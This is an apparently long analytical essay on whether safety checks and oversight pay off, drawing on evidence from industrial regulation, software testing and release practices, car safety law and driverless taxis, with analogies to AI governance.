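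Economists usually distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, regulation leads firms to innovate more. In the strong form, the innovations save or earn firms more than they spend on compliance, leaving them better off. If a rule forces a factory to spend $10 million on a new process that then saves it $4 million, the weak form holds and the strong form fails.

The evidence supports the weak form much more than the strong form. A 2013 review of two decades of research by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly clear support for the weak form and mixed results for the strong form. An earlier study of about 4,200 facilities in seven countries, by Paul Lanoie and colleagues, found strong support for the weak form and none for the strong form.

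Economists tend to distrust the strong form because it assumes that firms miss profitable opportunities until a regulator forces them to look. Big firms can miss them, as the Indian mills did. But at the mills, consultants who knew the industry picked the 38 practices and helped each plant adopt them. A legislature writing one rule for a whole economy knows much less about each firm, so its rule is less likely to also raise profits.

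Even the weak form looks doubtful for apps, where the number of new products fell sharply. For AI, the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, information about regulation increased managers' plans to file patents in healthcare and reduced them in retail. Brookings suggests that regulation might slow innovation at firms that use AI while encouraging firms that make it to invest in areas they had neglected. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and plans to file patents may not lead to profits.

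### Self-regulation without penalties

If laws are blunt, an industry might prefer to regulate itself. The American chemical industry tried this in 1989, when its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, particularly after the deadly accident at Bhopal in India in 1984. Members committed to codes of good environmental and safety practice, but faced no explicit penalty for falling short.

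In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the environmental records of members and non-members. They found no evidence that joining had sped up members' improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

A later review, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), explains why. One firm's accident hurts the whole industry, so every firm wants the others to be careful. But a firm that pays for a safety upgrade keeps only part of the benefit, like the bank whose phone calls would mainly have protected its customers. Giving every member a badge makes this worse, because careless firms can share the reputation that careful firms have paid to build, and so have the most to gain from joining.

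Members of a safety scheme can have low injury rates even if the scheme does nothing. Levine gives the example of the Voluntary Protection Programs, a federal scheme that recognises workplaces with good safety records. Its members have injury rates far below their industry average, but they need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods, and the methods have no effect. After two years, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have low injury rates and appear to have improved since adopting the methods. A certificate for responsible AI that went only to firms with few recorded incidents would produce similarly misleading statistics.

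Self-regulation can work better than this. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He adds that, according to a government report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care later fulfil its promise. AI developers' voluntary safety commitments raise the same questions of who checks them and what happens to a company that breaks them.

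### Which kinds paid for themselves

| Measure | Did it pay those who bore the cost? | Did anyone else gain? | Nearest form of AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control and better management in Indian mills | Very probably, within a year | Not measured | Logging errors and reviewing them daily |
| Random safety inspections | Unknown, because nobody measured compliance costs | Yes, workers had fewer injuries | Outside audits with legal force |
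| Letting users adjust a model | Yes, they were more accurate and earned more | Not measured | Letting staff edit or overrule AI output |
| EU data protection law | Not for the developers who left or stayed out | Apps became less intrusive, but there were far fewer of them | The same legal duties for every product |
| Responsible Care in its early years | Not measured | No sign of it in members' environmental records | Voluntary commitments without penalties |

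Checking clearly benefited the person or firm doing it only where they also suffered from the mistakes. Where mistakes harmed other people, the safety gains came from inspectors and laws, and King and Lenox detected none from the voluntary programme. This is roughly what the economic models predict, and it is a reason to be wary of citing the Indian mills as evidence that a company will profit from protecting strangers.

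Both clear successes also built the check into the work, so nothing had to wait for approval. The form of oversight managers complain about most is the review committee that delays an AI project for months, and none of these studies measured whether its reviews are worth the delay.

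## Software testing: when checking code saves time

Programmers have argued for decades about whether checks slow them down, and they have kept better records than most people who work under oversight. Many software firms have also stopped having a committee approve each release and instead run automated tests that take minutes. Software is therefore a useful precedent for a firm choosing between an AI review board and automated checks.

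### How the checks work

An automated test is a small program that runs another program and compares the result with the right answer. If the bank's customer-service agent may refund fees of up to $50, one test requests $49 and checks that the refund goes through, and another requests $51 and checks that it doesn't. Once somebody has written the tests, a computer can repeat them thousands of times at almost no cost.

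In test-driven development, programmers write each test before the code it checks. They watch the test fail, write just enough code to make it pass, and move on to the next small piece of the program. The order matters partly because of deadlines. Programmers interviewed for *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) said that when they left testing until last, they were more likely to skip it or test only the critical parts, particularly if time was short.

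In continuous integration, everyone on a team merges their work into a shared copy of the code, typically at least once a day, and a server runs the tests on each merge. Programmers then learn about a fault while they still remember the change that caused it. In a staged release, the firm sends a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for crashes and complaints, and sends it to everyone else only if things look normal. If they don't, the firm restores the old version, which programmers call a rollback.

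### Writing the test first

The best-known evidence on test-driven development comes from one team at IBM and three at Microsoft, which Nachiappan Nagappan and three colleagues described in 2008. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) explains that they compared each team with another that worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager, but did not write tests first. The software consultant Allan Kelly reproduces the results:

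| Team | Defects relative to the size of the code, compared with the other team |
|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 39% fewer |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% fewer |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% fewer |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% fewer |

The improvement can last. *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, by Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, followed an IBM team that used test-driven development for five years and ten releases, and found that quality stayed better than before.

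Project managers estimated that test-driven development added 15–35% to development time, according to *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (2017). A 32-person Microsoft team that introduced automated tests without writing them before the code had a less favorable trade-off. The team's development time rose by 30% and its defects fell by 20.9%, according to *A practical guide towards agile test-driven development for scientific software projects* (2020).

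Nobody assigned these teams at random, and a team that takes up a demanding practice is probably more careful to begin with. Experiments avoid this problem and tend to find smaller benefits. In one that *TDFlow* (2025) summarises, George and Williams split 24 professional engineers into two groups. The test-first group's code did 18% better on independent tests but took 16% longer to write.

*The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (Rafique and Mišić, 2013) combined 27 studies and found a small overall improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. Quality improved much more in the industrial studies than in the academic ones, but productivity also fell much more. One reason may be that students usually write a small program over a few hours, which is too little time for either effect to appear in full. Industrial studies are also more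 likely to compare teams that chose their own methods, so existing differences between the teams could explain part of the larger gain in quality.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020), a later set of 12 experiments with students and professionals, is less encouraging. It found that people new to test-driven development wrote slightly better code when they worked in small steps and tested after each one than when they wrote the tests first. Writing tests first lowered quality more for the professionals than for the students. Both methods involve tests, so the result is not evidence against testing. It suggests that beginners gain nothing from writing the tests first, and perhaps that most of the benefit comes from checking often. *An industry experiment on the effects of test-driven development* points out that experiments with professionals remain scarce.

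Preventing defects can take more time than fixing them. Suppose a feature takes 100 working days to write and contains 50 defects. Writing tests first adds 25 days and prevents 30 of the defects. The team saves time only if those 30 would have taken more than 25 days to find and fix later, an average of nearly seven hours each.

### Do late defects cost 100 times more?

Textbooks and consultants have long repeated that a defect costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. SAS relies on a milder version of this idea when it argues that AI governance pays off by catching faults during development.

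The evidence that delayed issues are harder to resolve is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for the claim to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm's book drew on large projects of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. The paper found only nine sources based on real projects, and the data for many of them is no longer available. A table in a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's book used real project data.

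Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, using tens of thousands of defect records. Developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the stage at which each defect arose and the stage at which somebody removed it. A selection of the results:

| Defect arose in | Removed in | Median minutes per defect | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
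| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements | Unit test (of one small piece) | 10 | 40 |
| Requirements | System test (of the whole program) | 24 | 126 |
| Code | Code review | 10 | 35 |
| Code | System test | 13 | 47 |
| Code | Acceptance test (with users) | 16 | 60 |

Some late defects took two or three times longer to fix, far less than 100 times. In nearly every comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. There was no evidence of a large effect, but individual defects varied so much that moderate increases could have gone undetected.

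The sample was also unusual because all the teams used a disciplined method that includes personal reviews and coaching, and half of the projects lasted about two months or less. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. The results may not hold for large, old, tangled systems. Boehm found that the effort needed to fix a defect rose less steeply with delay in small projects.

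Most importantly, the records stop before customers receive the software. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older sources reported steep increases well before delivery, and that the newer data don't show them. That is a good answer to the older sources, but the cost of faults in live systems remains untested.

The team in the earlier example spent 25 days preventing 30 defects. At the median times in the table, preventing those defects would save between five and twelve hours of work. Test-driven development can still be worthwhile, but its benefits must come mainly from other sources, such as code that is easier to change later or failures that never reach a customer. Similarly, an AI governance vendor that says early review saves rework should be able to show how many hours of rework its customers used to do.

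### Releasing often, and asking permission

For more than a decade, DORA, a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018, has surveyed technology workers about how they release software. Its most famous finding is that teams that release more often tend to have fewer failed releases. The older view was that each release is dangerous, so a careful firm should make few and inspect each one thoroughly.

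DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses. About 16% of respondents worked at organisations that released several times a day, and 24% at ones that released less than once a month. DORA sorted teams into seven types, and the two that did well on both speed and stability made up nearly 40% of the sample. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth".

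That conclusion goes too far. Good teams may be both fast and stable because they have better engineers and newer systems, even if any one team would break more things by hurrying. The survey also has the same self-report problem as the executive surveys, because one person describes both the team's practices and its results.

Some of the correlation between frequent releases and stability may come from how DORA measures stability, which is partly by the share of releases that need an immediate fix. Suppose a team writes 20 changes, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. If it releases them one at a time, about 2% of its releases will fail. If it releases them all together, that release has a 33% chance of failing. The code is equally good in both cases, but the team looks far more stable if it releases each change separately.

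Small releases make failures easier to diagnose because there is one change to examine instead of 20. They also make it easier to undo a faulty change without undoing 19 good ones.

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who led DORA's early surveys, compared teams that needed permission from an outside manager or a change board with teams that did not. Teams that needed permission released more slowly and less often and took longer to recover from failures, but they did not have fewer failures. Large releases may also help explain this. The book recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests check it. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", although this is partly circular, because slow release is part of the definition of a low performer.

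A board may catch so little because its members usually read a summary of the change some time after the programmer wrote it, and a problem like a missing check on line 212 will not be in the summary. Meanwhile, the waiting changes pile up into a larger and riskier release.

| | Automated check | Outside approval board |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | How the program behaves | A description of the change |
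| Wait | Usually minutes or hours | Often days or weeks |
| Cost of one more check | Nearly zero | More of the members' time |
| Best at | Faults that somebody has thought to test for | Whether the firm should make the change at all |

Still, these surveys don't prove that boards are useless. Banks and hospitals probably have more boards than start-ups, and more old systems that break easily. A firm may also set up a board because its releases kept failing. The board could then be preventing some failures even if the firm still has a typical number of them. Better evidence would be the failure rates of the same firms before and after they abolished their boards.

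### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools have strained this system of checks. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput (the speed and volume of releases) and 7.2% more instability. RedMonk (2025) noted that a year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

DORA found no sign that heavy AI users suffered less from unstable releases than other teams did, as they might if they could fix problems faster. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA compared people at one moment, as it acknowledges in a note, so the results don't prove that AI caused the instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

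More recent reports suggest that human review has become the bottleneck. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) analyses more than 28 million automated build-and-test runs on CircleCI, a continuous integration platform. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report in which teams described pressure on reviews and worries about reliability. Both companies sell tools for this problem, but simple arithmetic supports their claim. If a team can review 50 changes a week and AI raises its output from 40 to 80, the queue grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, a new change waits six weeks for review.

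Spotify's programmers more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. *TDFlow* proposes dividing the work differently, with people writing the tests, AI writing code to pass them, and people checking the result. This would offset much of the extra time that test-driven development takes.

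DORA's latest publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a framework for translating engineering metrics into business value, according to InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026). Google Cloud warns in its summary of a "J-curve", in which returns dip before they rise. That may well be right, but when the seller predicts a dip, customers will find it harder to tell when an investment has failed.

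### A safer language in Android

Some checks take almost no extra time because they come with the programmer's tools. Android, Google's phone operating system, contains a lot of code in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers often exploit such mistakes. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by checking code before it runs.

Google adopted Rust for security, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it also sped up development. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate was about a quarter of the C++ rate.

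The difference in security is even larger. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but even at 5.6 vulnerabilities, the top of a standard 95% range for a single case, Rust's rate would still be about 900 times lower. A bigger worry is that the C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had much longer to find faults in that code.

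Google's engineers also chose which parts of Android to write in Rust. If they used it mostly for new, self-contained components, while many C++ changes repaired old, tangled ones, the Rust changes would have gone more smoothly in any language. Vander Stoep reduces this problem by comparing changes of similar size from developers who often work in both languages, but changes of similar size can still differ in difficulty. The fourfold gap in rollbacks is probably due in part to Rust, but how much is uncertain.

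The figures leave out the cost of adopting Rust, which included training Google's programmers. Vander Stoep suspects that their growing expertise explains much of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024. A firm that gave up after a year might have seen mostly costs. Rust is also free, so Google's rivals can get the same benefits.

### CrowdStrike: a small fault with a large bill

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. An automatic validator had passed the update because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 would be there. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them had to be repaired by hand.

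A staged release would have caught this fault almost immediately. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once to help detect new attacks quickly. Testing the update on 1% of the machines for an hour would have delayed protection only slightly and limited the crashes to about 85,000 machines.

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions.

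CrowdStrike did surprisingly well after the outage. It kept 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, before counting upgrades. Its revenue for the financial year ending in January 2025 grew by 29% to $3.95 billion, less than those customers lost in the outage. Its shares fell by about a third within weeks, but a year later they were worth more than before the outage.

CrowdStrike's revenue growth slowed from 32% in the quarter before the effects showed to 29% and then 25% in the next two. If the outage caused all of that slowdown, it cost the company about $85 million in revenue over those two quarters, including the discounts and free products it gave to keep customers. The company also had legal and repair costs, and it may have lost some sales later. But growth had been slowing before the outage, so part of the loss would have happened anyway.

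Suppose the eventual cost to CrowdStrike is $500 million, and that without staged release such an outage has a 2% chance of happening each year. Staged release would then be worth about $10 million a year to the company, and at least $108 million a year to its large customers. If it cost $30 million a year, a company that looked only at its own accounts would skip it. (In reality it probably costs much less than that, and CrowdStrike adopted it after the outage. The likeliest explanation for its absence is that the company misjudged the risk, but a company that expected to pay the whole $5.4 billion would have had more reason to look.)

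### What carries over to AI oversight

Testing is most worthwhile when results come quickly, repeating the test costs little, and the firm itself suffers from the failures it misses. AI systems meet these conditions unevenly.

Fast checks are easy to set up. A team can run a set of test requests whenever it changes an AI system's instructions or moves to a new model, just as it would for ordinary code. DORA's findings are a reason not to send every such change to a committee. They are less relevant to a committee deciding whether an agent should handle refunds at all, because no automated test can answer that question.

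Repeating a test costs more for a language model than for ordinary software, and one successful result is weak evidence because the model can answer the same request differently each time. If a system errs on average once in 1,000 requests, a team needs to run about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At two cents each, those requests cost $60, provided a computer can recognise the error, as it can when an agent refunds too much. If a lawyer has to spend two minutes on each answer, the same test takes 100 hours. Another AI model could check the answers cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, much as CrowdStrike's validator was built on the same false assumption as the update it checked.

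Staged release works when failures show up quickly and the firm can undo them. If an agent crashes or annoys customers, the firm will notice in the first 1% of the rollout. But a lending model that unfairly rejects good applicants may run for a year before anyone notices, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot withdraw them.

A company has more reason to test its AI system when it bears the losses from errors itself. A retailer whose AI system breaks its own checkout page loses sales within minutes, so it will pay for tests without persuasion. A company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice may not find out until its customers are penalized, and if its contract caps what it owes them, better testing could cost it more than the mistakes do.

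## Car safety: what buyers paid for and what law required

Seat belts should be easier to sell than most AI oversight, because the person paying for the belt is usually the person it protects. Yet American car makers insisted for decades that "safety doesn't sell". Buyers eventually paid for safety, but mostly after someone began measuring it for them. The largest early gains came from equipment that the law required in every car.

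### Ford's safety year

Ford's 1956 cars had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way gradually in a crash, and a mirror less likely to shatter. For another $25, buyers could add seat belts and padding. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Ford dropped the theme within months. Robert McNamara, a Ford vice-president, had championed the campaign, and Curbside Classic, a site about old cars, attributes the best-known verdict on it to Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a page from The Henry Ford museum, traces the industry's saying that safety doesn't sell to this episode.

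Ronan argues that this verdict was wrong. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. The market shares he reproduces explain why people still disagree:

| Share of new US cars | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford gained market share in 1956, the year of its safety campaign, so the campaign drove away few buyers, if any. Chevrolet gained about three times as much, most likely because it had restyled its cars for 1956 while Ford had barely changed its own. In 1957 Ford introduced a new body and overtook Chevrolet, with the safety package still on sale.

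Some Ford officials said the campaign had helped sell about 200,000 more cars than expected. That figure probably came from a company questionnaire in which 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford, since 14% of the brand's 1.47 million customers is about 206,000. If so, the estimate assumes that none of those people would have bought a Ford anyway.

The options are better evidence of demand. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding, which cost $16 by itself, and 11% ordered belts. Shortages may have limited belt orders, because Ford had suddenly asked for 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Still, most people did not want belts. Nash fitted them to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 belts had been used.

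Ford sold the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars. Making belts standard would have cost it about $37.5 million a year, an expense its rivals would not have had. General Motors (GM) may also have pressured Ford to stop. Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, wrote that GM executives complained to Ford that talk of crashes discouraged people from driving. With half the market, GM would have borne about half of any fall in total sales.

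### An airbag nobody ordered

Between 1974 and 1976, GM offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars. It expected to sell 100,000 cars with them but built about 10,000, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on interviews with dealers and consumers and found that fears and doubts had let buyers dismiss airbags as poor value.

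According to MotorBiscuit, a GM executive had told the Senate that the airbag option would cost around $200. That was not obviously poor value. About 26,000 Americans died in cars in 1975, when there were roughly 100 million cars on the road. If airbags prevent one in eight of those deaths and a car lasts ten years, they save one life for every 3,000 or so cars, at a cost of about $600,000. Almost no owner would ever have benefited, and in 1974 nobody had published figures that buyers could have used to estimate the benefit.

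The failure is also weak evidence about what a determined seller could have achieved, because GM was resisting a federal airbag requirement and strong sales would have helped the case for one. Nader later attacked GM in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* for abandoning a commitment to fit airbags in its large 1982 cars.

### What the 1966 law bought

In 1966, a year after Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. It let the federal government set minimum safety standards for every new car and required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered equipment such as seat belts and steering columns.

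The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in 2004 that vehicle safety features had saved 328,551 lives since 1960, including 24,561 in 2002. Seat belts accounted for just over half of the total. NHTSA also estimated that its standards added $839 to the cost of an average 2001 car. Americans were buying about 17 million new cars and light trucks a year, so at roughly $800 each the standards cost about $14 billion a year, or about $550,000 per life saved. At the time, the government valued preventing a death at $3 million.

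That is an excellent return for society, even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three. The estimate may well overstate the law's effect, because NHTSA counted features that manufacturers had fitted voluntarily and assumed that people drove the same way with them as without them. Belts also protect only the people who wear them, which in the early 1980s was about one American in seven. Use rose mainly after states began to require it in 1984. Ronan claims that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, but he multiplies Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives a year by ten years, which assumes that every car on the road would have had belts at once and that everyone would have worn them.

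The law also removed the problem Ford had faced in 1956. Once every manufacturer had to fit seat belts, fitting them gave no company an advantage, but a company no longer risked losing sales to a rival that left them out.

### When buyers could see the difference

NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, started its own tests in 1995. The European programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997 and gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star. The car's sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months after the first results, although manufacturers had complained that no car could.

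IIHS found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". But manufacturers also learned to design for the tests. In 2012 IIHS added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. When it later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, only one did equally well.

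Buyers showed much less interest in protecting other people. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately. A car first earned five stars for protecting its occupants in 2001, but none earned the maximum of four stars for protecting pedestrians until 2005. Some of what buyers pay for, such as a heavier vehicle, makes others less safe. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated in 2014 that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%.

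In the best-known study of what buyers would pay for airbags, Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston (1995) analysed households' choices among new cars with and without them. They estimated that buyers came to value an airbag at more than it cost as they learned about airbags from earlier owners and news reports. On this evidence, the market was delivering airbags without needing a mandate. Lee Iacocca's career is consistent with this. As president of Ford in 1971, he told President Nixon that safety rules were killing the business. By 1990 his new company, Chrysler, was fitting driver airbags as standard in its American-built cars and advertising them.

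However, the market in the study was regulated. Starting with the 1987 model year, manufacturers had to fit a growing share of their cars with either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Many drivers hated the automatic belts, so airbags appealed partly as a way to avoid them. The study is good evidence that informed buyers will pay for their own protection, but weaker evidence that airbags would have spread as quickly without the rule.

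### Why Volvo stayed small

Volvo is the car maker most likely to gain a competitive advantage from safety. Its engineer Nils Bohlin developed the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the company has built its brand on safety ever since. That reputation is hard for rivals to copy, and it probably helps Volvo charge more and keep customers.

Volvo is famous for safety, but it sold about 763,000 cars in 2024, roughly one in every hundred sold worldwide. Ford bought Volvo's car business for $6.45 billion in 1999 and agreed to sell it for $1.8 billion in 2010. Many things besides safety affected that price, but Volvo's reputation did not guarantee Ford a good return.

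One reason is that rivals could copy Volvo's safety equipment, if not its reputation. Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point belt patent, and regulators later made such belts compulsory. Crash ratings then let any car maker show that its cars were safe too. IIHS found nine 2011 models with no driver deaths in the United States, and only one was a Volvo. Safe cars become more common as the market rewards safety more. Volvo's cars are also fairly expensive, and most buyers weigh safety against price, space and looks.

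A reputation can also stop matching the product. In 1990 Volvo ran an advertisement in which a monster truck crushed every car in a row except the Volvo. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the others. Volvo and its advertising agency each paid $150,000 to settle federal charges.

### What failure costs

Even if buyers won't pay extra for safety, they might punish a firm whose products prove unsafe. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman tested this in 1985 by looking at share prices around recalls of drugs and cars. For example, if shares in a car maker worth $40 billion fall 1% more than the market on the day it announces a recall, its owners lose $400 million. If the repairs cost $50 million, investors must be expecting another $350 million in lost sales, lawsuits or other damage.

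Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that rivals' shares fell too. Losses that large would be a strong private incentive for safety. But in 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the sample, and found little sign of either effect. In 1996 Brad Barber and Masako Darrough, using a longer record of American and Japanese manufacturers, again found that recalls cost shareholders money. The disagreement isn't surprising, because a car maker's shares can easily move by 1.5% in a day for unrelated reasons, so even an average over 100 recalls has a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

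The effect of a safety defect on sales varies widely and does not always match the danger. GM took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that its compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. It paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, but its US sales rose by about 5% in 2014, the year of the recall. By contrast, Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to 12,000 in 1991, after a 1986 television report on cars that supposedly accelerated by themselves. NHTSA concluded in 1989 that most of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Buyers respond to defects they hear about and believe are real, so firms have a reason to manage publicity as well as risk.

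### Do good brakes let a car go faster?

Advocates of AI governance often say that cars can go fast because they have brakes. In 1975 Peltzman made a more pessimistic version of this argument, called risk compensation. He argued that when a car protects its driver better, careless driving becomes less dangerous for the driver, so people drive more carelessly.

If new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, drivers would have to crash 25% more often to cancel the benefit to occupants. If they crash only 10% more often, occupant deaths still fall by 12%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 10%.

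Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the new standards. Actual deaths up to 1972 were about the same as he predicted. He concluded that drivers had cancelled out the entire benefit, with fewer deaths inside cars and more among pedestrians.

Most later work disagrees with Peltzman about the size of the effect. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's data mixed regulated cars with trucks and motorcycles. He compared vehicles directly and found fewer occupant deaths in regulated cars and no offsetting rise in pedestrian deaths. John Graham and Steven Garber showed that Peltzman's result depended heavily on the form of his equation, and that a reasonable alternative implied the standards had saved many lives. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state belt laws and found no significant sign of riskier driving, though the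 laws saved fewer lives than NHTSA had forecast. It now looks very unlikely that riskier driving cancels out all the lives saved by belts.

Brakes are different because a driver can feel them working. In the 1980s researchers followed a Munich taxi company in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes and others, otherwise identical, did not. The company assigned most cabs to drivers at random and rotated the rest. Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Observers posing as passengers, who didn't know which cabs had anti-lock brakes, found that drivers of those cabs cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Those drivers also drove faster at one of four measuring points.

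The accident rate fell in the fourth year for both kinds of cab. The researchers credited a new company policy under which drivers had to pay part of the repair bills and the worst drivers could be dismissed.

So the slogan is partly true, but it describes a benefit to the driver. If brakes stop a car with 20% more force, the driver can go about 10% faster and still stop in the same distance. But if the car hits a pedestrian before the driver reacts, it hits with 20% more energy. An advocate therefore cannot count both the full gain in speed and the full gain in safety from the same brakes. A firm that uses better monitoring to give its AI agents more freedom is making the same trade, which may be a good one.

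Not all safety technology has this problem. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and NHTSA estimated that it cuts single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs. Drivers rarely notice it, so they may not compensate for it, although it also helps in different situations from anti-lock brakes.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis are an AI product whose makers face the car industry's incentives. In 2023, the two companies running them in San Francisco were Cruise, owned by GM, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

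On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, misread the collision as a side impact, and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, as Cruise later acknowledged. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The department called the cars unsafe and, KQED reported, alleged that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety data.

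Cruise had hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm's report described poor disclosure more than a cover-up. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise meant to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes stopped it from playing, and Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

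Waymo kept growing. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September. (Nearly half of its miles carried no passenger, so popularity may not yet mean profit.)

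Waymo's crash record is very good. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same places. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes. They include about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a number, that is a reduction of around 85% or more. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and drowsy ones, so a sober and attentive person would do better than it. Human drivers in the US kill a little over one person per 100 million miles,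 so Waymo's mileage is still too low to show much about deaths alone.

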